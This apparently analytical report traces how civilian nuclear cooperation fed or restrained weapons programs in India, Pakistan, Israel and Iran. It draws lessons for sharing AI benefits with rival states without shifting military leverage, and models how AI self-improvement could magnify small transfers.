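The CIRUS reactor started in 1960 and could make up to about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. India learned to make fuel for it from its own uranium. In 1964 India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, using published methods and some design help from an American firm. The United States also trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers. The device that India exploded on 18 May 1974 used roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that it had kept its word. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation.

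The heavy water, much of the training and the reprocessing methods thus came through the American program. Canada separately donated the reactor, and India supplied the uranium and designed the device. India did not need to steal anything to build it. This is the clearest case of civilian help being used to make a weapon.

India's situation had changed since 1956. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Even if suppliers judged India's aims correctly when they signed the agreements, they could still have misjudged what a later Indian government would do under a new threat. They also had less to lose than India's neighbors, because India's own nuclear test mainly weakened Pakistan's military position.

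### Pakistan, Israel and Iran

The United States provided Pakistan with training and a small research reactor, and Canada sold it a power reactor. According to Miller, the power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after Pakistan started its weapons program. Neither reactor made the material for Pakistan's first bombs.

Pakistan made the enriched uranium for its bombs with centrifuges, which spin uranium as a gas. A. Q. Khan stole the designs in the 1970s from a Dutch contractor where he worked, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. China later gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design. Atoms for Peace contributed trained people, and the civilian program let Pakistan justify its fuel plants, but theft and Chinese help contributed much more.

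Israel also got a small American research reactor, which was open to inspection. Israel made its plutonium elsewhere, at Dimona, where France secretly helped it build a much larger reactor and a reprocessing plant from the late 1950s. Norway sold Israel heavy water. American investigators long suspected that Israel had also obtained highly enriched uranium from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, but they never proved it.

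The United States gave Iran a research reactor that started up in Tehran in 1967, along with highly enriched fuel and training. This help ended after the 1979 revolution. Iran based its enrichment program on centrifuge designs and parts that it bought from Khan's network, and China supplied uranium and technical help. Russia finished a power reactor at Bushehr that a German company had begun.

In 2010, Iran started enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent and said it needed the fuel for the Tehran reactor. Enriching uranium to that level completes most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Iran's civilian justification for this step was a reactor that the United States had given to a previous Iranian government 43 years earlier.

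Five of today's nuclear states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Pakistan) have knowingly or unwittingly helped others get the bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Of the four recipients discussed here, only India relied mainly on openly supplied civilian technology. The other three got their decisive help, a plutonium complex or the means to enrich uranium, from outside the American program.

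### Does civilian help lead to weapons programs?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this across countries using the same set of more than 2,000 agreements. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He concluded that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raises the risk. India fits this pattern well, since it received such help before the threat from China grew.

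The same journal printed replies the following year in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. One of the critics, Matthew Kroenig, had found support in his own research for the narrower claim that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they received sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler also dispute that result, reporting in *Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* that it no longer holds once they use fuller measures of what each state could do for itself.

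Reverse causation is a problem for any study of this kind, because a government that already wants a bomb has more reason to seek foreign help. The suppliers' choice of partners is another problem, because if they favor strategic partners in dangerous regions, the countries that receive more help may also have more reason to want weapons.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation, which earlier work had ignored although it is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states receiving help with the fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mining to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which the agency exists partly to prevent. The correlation may arise because states planning a weapons program ask for more fuel-cycle projects, but it would still be a useful warning.

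Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, scientists with foreign training and contacts may find it easier to leave, or may prefer research they can publish. If so, counting agreements would overstate how much capability a recipient gains.

### What Miller's numbers can and cannot rule out

Miller asks whether countries that build power reactors are more likely to seek weapons. This leaves out research reactors, which were part of the help that mattered most in India. It also leaves out more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a plant.

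He finds 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, ten had an energy program at some point during the effort, but the energy program came first in only five. One of the five is Iran, whose reactor project had stopped by the time its weapons program began. Of the five, only Argentina already had a power reactor operating, and scholars disagree about whether it wanted a bomb at all.

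Miller compares probabilities by treating each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation. The result depends on what counts as an energy program.

| Definition of an energy program | Yearly chance of starting a weapons program, with one | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17 percent | 0.25 percent |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51 percent | 0.20 percent |

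The higher rate in the second comparison rests on few cases, about 4 new weapons programs in 780 country-years with an energy program and 11 in 5,418 without one. Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialized. After Miller controls for these differences, the odds of starting a weapons program are 40 percent higher with an energy program, while industrial capacity multiplies them by about seven. Across nine versions of the analysis, the estimated effect of energy programs is negative in seven and never clearly different from zero.

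With only 15 new weapons programs in the data, a statistical test could easily miss a real effect. A rough 95 percent interval around the raw comparison in the second row runs from odds a fifth lower to odds eight times higher. Miller acknowledges the low statistical power, but points out that most of his estimates are small and negative, whereas the usual view predicts a large positive effect. His results are good evidence against a very strong link between power reactors and weapons programs, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

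Once a country had decided to seek a bomb, having an energy program made little clear difference to whether it succeeded. Four of nine countries with such a program acquired weapons (44 percent), compared with three of eight without one (38 percent). If North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, is counted as having a program, the rates become 50 and 29 percent. Reclassifying one country changes the comparison too much for it to be a sound basis for policy.

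Miller thinks nuclear energy programs make weapons technically easier to build but politically harder to pursue. Energy programs attract attention because they involve foreign purchases, large buildings and inspectors. He checked this using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programs in 15 countries. The assessments underestimated 15 percent of the weapons programs in countries with an energy program and 52 percent of those in countries without one. States pursuing a bomb also faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had an energy program, compared with 9 percent if they did not. Sanctions hurt more when a country depends on imported reactor fuel.

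But more attention did not make the assessments much more accurate. They were right 37 percent of the time for countries with energy programs and 33 percent for the rest. The main difference was that analysts overestimated progress 48 percent of the time for countries with energy programs, compared with 15 percent for the rest. This error may be tolerable for preventing proliferation, but it is more worrying for avoiding preventive war, because a state that overestimates a rival's progress toward a bomb may attack a program that would never have produced one.

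Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. Small research projects spread skills, but a government can do without them fairly easily, so the threat of losing them may not restrain it much. Nuclear power stations are expensive, visible and hard to run without foreign suppliers. In Miller's account, Sweden began its energy program in the 1940s partly to make plutonium for weapons, but the program became so dependent on American technology that using it to make weapons would have crippled it.

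Neither study measures how much bargaining power a country gains before it builds a weapon. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programs. Such a country may be able to build a bomb at fairly short notice. Miller reasonably considers that ability less dangerous than an arsenal. In the bargaining models, however, if a country is credibly expected to become stronger, that can affect what its neighbors will concede or whether they will attack, even before it does.

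### Technology in return for restraint

Safeguards were the first attempt to make peaceful-use promises enforceable. A country declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check its records, measure samples and use seals and cameras to detect removals. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

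The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned these separate arrangements into a general exchange. It recognized the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons as nuclear-weapon states. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in return the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear-weapon states also promised to pursue disarmament.

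The exchange was weaker than it sounds for its first two decades, because states that stayed outside could still buy much of the same technology. India's test led the main exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States began to require buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The group did not adopt the same rule until 1992.

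Safeguards may also detect a diversion too late to stop it. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but it estimates that turning the metal into weapon parts could take as little as 7 to 10 days. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, doubts that the system can react quickly enough. At large plants, measurement error could hide a diversion. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that worries inspectors.

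Even so, far fewer countries have the bomb than many people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. Stafford and Trager, whose model of sharing for restraint was inspired by this treaty, write that about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and 9 have done so. They think civilian assistance was important in persuading countries like Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons.

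Both examples also had other causes. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for money and security assurances as well as reactor fuel, and it did not control the launch codes. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 partly because it hoped to buy power reactors. It did not start building its first one until 2022, so the promise of reactors alone can hardly explain four decades of restraint.

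Many of the 40 capable countries were American allies under a nuclear umbrella, or had little use for a bomb. Others gave up weapons programs under pressure, as Taiwan and South Korea did in the late 1970s after Washington threatened their security ties and nuclear supplies. But lasting offers of cooperation may be more effective than coercion. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) finds that they worked better in efforts to reverse weapons programs between 1945 and 2012.

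The exchange probably explains why some undecided governments held back, especially those that wanted nuclear power and saw only a modest advantage in weapons. It also made restraint less risky for a country whose neighbors had promised the same, since inspectors were monitoring those neighbors. It did not persuade governments that badly wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, built up its nuclear program anyway, and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

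### The attacks on Iran and new civilian agreements

Iran remained in the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main enrichment plants. In a 2015 agreement, it accepted tight limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States bombed the plants at Fordow and Natanz and facilities at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks Iran restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer verify where that stock was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

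Inspections have often failed to protect a program from attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes in its introduction that many of the programs states have targeted were peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) finds that states are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A transfer that the recipient welcomes may therefore still lead to a war between the recipient and a third state.

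Attacks can also make a program harder to monitor. After Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

Suppliers have tried to share reactors without sharing the means to make fissile material. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. The proposal failed to win agreement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and the Obama administration instead sought such limits in some of its agreements with individual countries. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to make nuclear fuel and to accept stricter inspections before receiving any controlled goods.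 The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that this "gold standard" was already in question as Washington negotiated with Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

The standard has proved hard to apply elsewhere. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating a civilian nuclear agreement, but Saudi Arabia had made no public pledge like the Emirati one. That same month the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which it had pressed in the 1970s to abandon a reprocessing plant. Debate has resumed over the possible spread of nuclear weapons to friendly states, as in Dalton (2026), *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and Its Discontents*.

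American bargaining power has also declined. Miller noted in 2017 that American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide, while Russia had become the dominant supplier. A buyer that dislikes one supplier's conditions can often go to another. A CNAS report on proliferation trends (2026) points to weakening sanctions and rivalry between the great powers. If Miller is right that political pressure kept energy programs from leading to weapons, the reassuring record he found up to 2009 may be a poor guide to the next few decades.

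### Which lessons apply to other technologies

A supplier of any durable technology has to allow for successor governments, since many years can pass between the supply of the technology and its later use. India's nuclear test came 18 years after the agreements, and in Iran the delay was more than four decades. The supplier should also consider what the recipient could build by combining everything it has received, including from other sellers.

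The case for sharing basic knowledge freely depends heavily on the particular properties of nuclear weapons. Governments could publish reactor physics in 1955 without enabling every reader to build a bomb because fissile material was still scarce and expensive to make. When skill or a copied file is enough to produce a dangerous capability, no comparable barrier limits what recipients can do with the knowledge they are given.

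Fissile material is also countable and cannot be copied. This advantage is shrinking even in the nuclear case, because centrifuge plants are much easier to hide than reactors. Miller cites research showing that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

Nuclear technology also has a fairly clear stopping point, since a state can run power stations for decades without making weapons-grade material. Stafford and Trager expect advanced AI to have a threshold too, but ordinary AI research brings immediate civilian and military benefits, so a recipient that stopped at a safe level would forgo the benefits of each further advance.

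An agreement to share such a technology would need another unit of measurement. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They do not try to work out how to quantify research gains in practice. Under either scheme, both sides would have to watch for cheating, and inspectors would have no stock of material to weigh.

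## Sharing benefits without transferring leverage

Nuclear suppliers wanted their customers to have electricity without the means to make a bomb. A state designing any concession can similarly try to raise the receiver's welfare without changing its chances of winning a war. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, calls this benefit-sharing and distinguishes it from power-sharing, which significantly changes the relative power of the giver and the receiver. Justen admits that the line between them is blurry, since even money becomes power if the sum is large and the giver can't take it back.

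### Why a small gain in strength adds up

Suppose a rival holds 0.30 of the benefits and has a 0.55 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of them. War is worth 0.44 per period to the rival and 0.36 to the giver, so the rival is dissatisfied with its 0.30. Both sides are very patient. In each round the giver can permanently transfer 0.10 of the benefits, in a form that raises the rival's chance of winning by 0.01 or 0.08.

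| Transfers so far | Rival's benefits | Rival's value of war, at 0.01 per transfer | Rival's value of war, at 0.08 per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.448 | 0.504 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.456 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Already satisfied | 0.632 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Already satisfied | 0.696 |

If each transfer adds 0.01 to the rival's odds, two transfers satisfy the rival, and the giver keeps 0.50, well above what it would get from war. If each adds 0.08, the rival remains dissatisfied until the fourth transfer, which leaves the giver with 0.30, less than it would have gotten by fighting at the start.

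As in Krainin's slow shifts, each rise of 0.08 is far below the threshold of 0.25, but four add up to 0.32. The giver also can't rely on going to war after the first transfer, because war would then be worth only 0.296 to it, slightly less than it would keep by making the other three. But if it switched after the first transfer to benefits that didn't improve the rival's odds, it could satisfy the rival and keep about 0.50.

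In this example, a transfer makes the rival less dissatisfied only if the welfare it adds exceeds 0.8 times the rise in the rival's odds. A benefit of 0.10 that raised those odds by more than 0.125 would make the rival more willing to fight. The transfer can therefore raise the odds somewhat, but the giver needs some idea of how much strength comes with each unit of welfare. Few governments could confidently tell in advance whether the gain in strength would be 0.01 or 0.08.

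### Ranking what a giver could share

The options below run roughly from those that pass on the least AI capability to those that pass on the most.

| What the giver shares | How it could strengthen the receiver's military | What the giver still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can pay for weapons or computing power | Later payments |
| Finished products, such as medicines or a diagnostic tool | They free up money, and some have military uses | The choice of products |
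| Hosted, monitored access to a model | Military work that the monitoring misses | Users, requests, speed and whether access continues |
| Supervised computing power | Training or running military models disguised as ordinary work | The permitted work and whether access continues |
| Chips | Training and running models of any kind | Later deliveries, and perhaps use, if built-in controls prove reliable |
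| Model weights | Any use, with the safeguards removed | Access to newer models |

Money is the first option to consider because it contains no AI capability, but it isn't always the safest. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that recipients may value cash more than equivalent goods because they can spend it on anything. They could therefore spend it on arms. The AI capability a rival can buy with cash depends on what sellers will supply, so a payment is safer if the rival can't use it to buy advanced chips.

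Goods are less flexible, but they can have a similar effect. If a government receives medicines that it would otherwise have bought, it can spend the savings on its army. A product that the government could not have bought frees up less of its budget.

With hosted access, the giver can more finely adjust what it offers. Justen suggests offering narrow models instead of general ones, or models one to three generations behind the best. The giver could also filter the answers, slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. Each restriction reduces the military risk but usually makes the offer less attractive.

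For computing power, Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers classify what customers are running, to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into the chips would need much more research. CNAS (2025) recommends that Washington support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. This could work for a government that mainly wants better public services, but probably not for one that wants military independence.

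### Fuel supply and sealed centrifuges

A country with nuclear power stations needs enriched fuel, but it doesn't need an enrichment plant if it can buy the fuel. In 2005, Russia agreed to supply fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and take back the used fuel, which contains plutonium. Iran accepted but kept its own enrichment program. When Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran at a joint venture in Russia, Iran refused to give up enrichment at home.

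Iran had a reason to distrust foreign suppliers, though it may also have wanted the option of a bomb. In the 1970s it bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment consortium based in France, but never received any enriched uranium from it. India had a similar experience with the United States, which promised fuel for the Tarapur power station but stopped supplying it after Congress tightened export rules in 1978. France then took over the supply.

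The International Atomic Energy Agency later set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails for political reasons. It holds about 90 tons, roughly enough for the core of one large reactor. The reserve weakens a supplier's threat to cut off fuel, though a country with several reactors would still depend on its usual sellers. Several developing countries were wary of such schemes because they feared losing the right to enrich uranium.

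Suppliers have also sold enrichment machines while keeping the design secret. The Enrichment Technology Company, a European manufacturer, provides centrifuges as "black boxes" to plants in France and New Mexico. Its staff assemble and install the machines, and the plant operator runs them without learning how to build more. France accepted these terms because it wanted to replace an old process that used a huge amount of electricity. France already had nuclear weapons, so the sale barely affected its military position.

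Sealing a centrifuge protects its design but doesn't control what it produces. An owner that expelled inspectors could try to rearrange sealed centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium. Similarly, if a state could run an AI model on its own computers but couldn't read the weights, it might be unable to copy the model but could still use it for military planning. Sealing also doesn't stop the receiver from developing its own technology. China bought centrifuge plants from Russia and later built centrifuges of its own design.

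### Weapon locks and missile defense

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough for American experts to describe without revealing sensitive details of their weapons.

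American officials saw more danger in sharing the same technology with Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), they feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A lock adds little to a rival's strength if its weapons are already on alert, but it may add more if the rival keeps them in storage for fear of losing control. RAND also thinks a lack of earlier contact between experts impeded cooperation with both Pakistan and China.

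President Reagan made the Soviet Union a much larger offer in the 1980s. He proposed to share the shield against nuclear missiles that his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to develop. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find the offer credible. He feared that a working shield would let the United States strike first without suffering much retaliation. At their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, he told Reagan that the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery.

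Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for at least ten years. The final American proposal would have kept both sides in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, for ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*. The research, development and testing that the treaty permitted would continue. Reagan believed Congress would not fund the program under Gorbachev's limits, according to Making the History of 1989, a collection of historical documents.

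Reagan afterward defended SDI, in *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*, as a guarantee against cheating and against some future "madman". If both countries had received a working shield at the same moment, it might have protected both. But the United States would have built it first, and Gorbachev would have had to rely on a promise from a country that no longer feared Soviet missiles. The locks were different because the Soviet Union had received the useful information at once.

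### What the AI proposals would trade

Justen suggests that benefit-sharing could persuade countries to join a coalition for safe AI development, and that it could protect the American lead, giving American developers time to slow down for safety work. The United States might offer competitors narrow AI systems that mainly help with defense, in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk projects and not to steal model weights. Allies in the chip supply chain might get money or military protection. One danger is that states would speed up their AI programs to be rewarded for slowing them down.

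Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop its most advanced AI work. China might worry that the United States would break the deal and keep a powerful technology to itself. Justen thinks the United States may also have to share power in return for a sacrifice of that size.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and using tools such as export controls to keep outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Recipients could choose among cash, cheaper access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, and training.

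O'Keefe recognizes that a member could take chips and weights and then leave the coalition. The shared benefits therefore have to help members while giving them little they could keep after leaving. The coalition's main penalty would be to cut off a member's supply of frontier AI. That penalty would be weaker if China built an independent chip industry. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join the coalition.

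Dennis and colleagues focus mostly on low- and middle-income countries, which are unlikely to fight a leading AI state. They recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications in areas such as health and farming. Like Stafford and Trager, they warn that sharing technology can draw a country that is far behind into a race.

Both rivals gain if the other's systems are less likely to cause an accident, but safety research shared for that purpose can have other uses. RAND points out that training a model on people's ratings, a common safety method, can also make it serve Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with hacking could be used to train it to hack better.

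Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They favor work on common protocols and on verification, which means checking claims such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research is riskier because inspectors might learn about a data center's security and a partner might hide a back door in the shared tools.

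Shared infrastructure and evaluations may be harder to offer without transferring leverage. Computers bought for safety experiments can also train other models, and testers often look for ways to get the best performance from a model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks. RAND prefers nontechnical subjects such as incident reporting, in which China already has practical experience. Cooperation on these subjects transfers little capability, but for the same reason it is unlikely to satisfy a rival that is threatening war.

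### When wealth becomes power

The most basic objection to separating benefits from leverage is that a richer and more productive country can build a stronger army. How much stronger depends on what the country does with its gains. In the model by Camacho and colleagues, a laggard that was certain of conflict put all its extra resources into weapons. The same payment might therefore add 0.01 to a government's odds of winning a war if it felt secure, and 0.08 if it was preparing for one. Sharing benefits would then be riskiest with rivals that expect war, which are also the ones the giver most needs to pacify.

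Justen cites the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. Washington wanted those countries to become stronger, so the plan provides little evidence about whether a state can safely enrich a rival.

A giver can reduce the leverage it transfers by choosing benefits that would stop if war began, like the tribute in Schwarz and Sonin's model. A yearly supply of medicine or hosted computing also gives the receiver little to fight with. The giver could also make the benefits conditional on limits to the receiver's military spending. Neither measure would prevent the receiver from slowly gaining power as its population becomes healthier and better educated.

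### When the giver can cut off the benefit

A benefit that the giver can end at will is safer for the giver, but the receiver may see it as barely a concession. At a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent benefit of 0.10 per period is worth 2.0 in total. If the receiver expects a 10 percent chance in each period that the giver will end it for good, the benefit is worth only about 0.69. In the earlier example, two such transfers would no longer satisfy the rival, even if each added only 0.01 to its odds.

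The receiver could also end up worse off than if it had refused. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and then face demands to change its policies or lose access. A leading state could create the dependence deliberately by restricting trade in a technology and then offering to lift the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Soviet leaders feared such dependence in 1947, when they turned down the Marshall Plan and pressed neighboring countries to do the same.

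One possible remedy is to give a third party control of a backup supply, as with the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan. For AI, a neutral country might host a model that neither rival could switch off alone. This would make the benefit more dependable, but it would also make it harder for the giver to stop the receiver from misusing the model. The receiver could also protect itself by keeping an independent AI industry, though many of these deals are meant to persuade it to give that industry up.

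### When the leader can stop paying

A leader that intends to share may lose its reason to do so once it is far enough ahead. Suppose the rival has received two transfers and now gets 0.50 of the benefits. As in the earlier example of a coming power shift, if new technology then raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.9, the rival can count on no more than 0.28, so it may attack first.

Even governments that face no such temptation often give less than they promised. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. They also discuss OpenAI's original structure, which capped investors' returns and directed any excess to a nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, after becoming far more valuable.

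Justen tentatively suggests escrow, in which each side deposits something valuable with a neutral party and loses it by breaking the agreement. The deposit would have to be very large. A leader that ended two transfers of 0.10 each would save 0.20 in every period, which is worth 4.0 at a discount factor of 0.95. Without other penalties, the leader would need to deposit four periods' worth of everything the two states are dividing. If the rival received the deposit after a breach, it could use it to pay for a war. Smaller deposits might still help when a leader is only slightly tempted to stop the transfers.

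Agreements could also proceed in steps that either side can reverse. For example, China might pause its frontier AI work without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States stopped sharing benefits. This works only while the United States would still worry about China restarting. Justen expects that sufficiently advanced AI could make all the usual ways of enforcing promises fail, and offers no solution.

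Shared control would give the receiver more than a promise of future benefits. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China back a single leading laboratory. If each government could block the use of a new model, neither would have to trust the other to share it later. But Justen counts this kind of veto as power-sharing. So a leader that wants its promise of benefits to survive a large shift in power may have to give up some of the control that benefit-sharing was supposed to protect.

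Spreading the physical infrastructure across several countries could have a similar effect. As O'Keefe describes, Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. An American government that depends on these suppliers has a reason to keep its promises to them. The government could give a rival the same kind of leverage by placing some of its essential data centers on the rival's territory, where the rival could cut the power. The rival could also seize the chips, so the government would have to count them as part of the concession.

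## Whether AI self-improvement makes small concessions decisive

A concession of AI capability may have a growing effect after the handover, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. A state that receives a stronger model can use it to build its next model sooner. The transfer might barely change the military odds in the first month but lead to the equivalent of a jump a year later. That depends on how much the added capability speeds up research and how much military power it brings.

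### How a small lead can grow

Suppose that capability, A, grows at a rate equal to A raised to a power β:

dA/dt = A^β.

This is only an illustration, with arbitrary units of capability and time. If β is below 1, a state's percentage growth rate falls as it advances. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the formula gives infinite capability at a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and thinks growth could follow such a rule only until some limit takes over.

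In this example, the leader starts with a capability of 1 and the laggard with 0.9, so the leader is 1.11 times as capable. The table shows both capabilities at time 1.9, and what the laggard's would be at that time if a gift had raised its starting level to 0.95.

| β | Leader | Laggard | Leader's level divided by laggard's | Laggard with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 1.05 | 3.70 |
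| 1 | 6.69 | 6.02 | 1.11 | 6.35 |
| 1.5 | 400 | 92 | 4.3 | 173 |

With β at 0.5, the lead shrinks in relative terms, and the gift raises the laggard's later level by about 3 percent. With β at 1.5, the lead grows to 4.3, and the same gift nearly doubles the laggard's later level.

In all three cases the laggard stays about 0.1 units of time behind, because it follows the leader's path from a slightly earlier point. The gap in capability can therefore widen even when the lag in months stays constant.

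The threshold at β = 1 resembles the threshold at a slope of 1 in Fearon's model of repeated concessions. But in Fearon's model, a runaway shift in the division happens only if the rival keeps demanding more and the giver keeps yielding, whereas with AI self-improvement a single transfer is enough.

The gift only narrows the gap in the table because both sides grow at the same speed from any given level. Suppose instead that the laggard has more computing power and grows 5 percent faster from any given level. With β at 1.5, the laggard reaches 312 by time 1.9 without the gift and about 1,230 with it, compared with the leader's 400. The leader would get little warning, since at time 1 the laggard with the gift is still slightly behind, at 3.98 to the leader's 4.00.

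A lead can also widen without growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink toward zero, which is hard if every round includes a long training run. He also gives examples of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. In one, A grows at the rate A log A, and a lead of 1.11 to 1 would become about 2.0 to 1 by time 1.9.

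### Estimates of the feedback

If computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of automated researchers. Progress then accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for duplicated work and for good ideas getting harder to find. Economists summarize this balance as the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. When research is fully automated, r above 1 means β above 1.

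In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The averages behind those estimates imply that β is about 1.39. At that value, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

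Suppose two developers follow that path four months apart. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. After 17 months, it is about 17 times as efficient as the follower's, though the follower is still four months behind.

This forecast should be distrusted for three reasons. Two of the three estimates have ranges that include values well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. Finally, the averages imply that adding researchers raises progress more than proportionally, whereas Ord and other modelers assume that duplicated work prevents this. If the gains were exactly proportional and r stayed the same, β would be about 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

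In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two things that r combines. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Capability, in this narrower sense, is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both must improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, because even a huge number of automated researchers would have to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks.

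Tadepalli's central estimates of the return are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. This happens in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. The main unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. Progress never keeps accelerating in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it does in 85 percent of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest.

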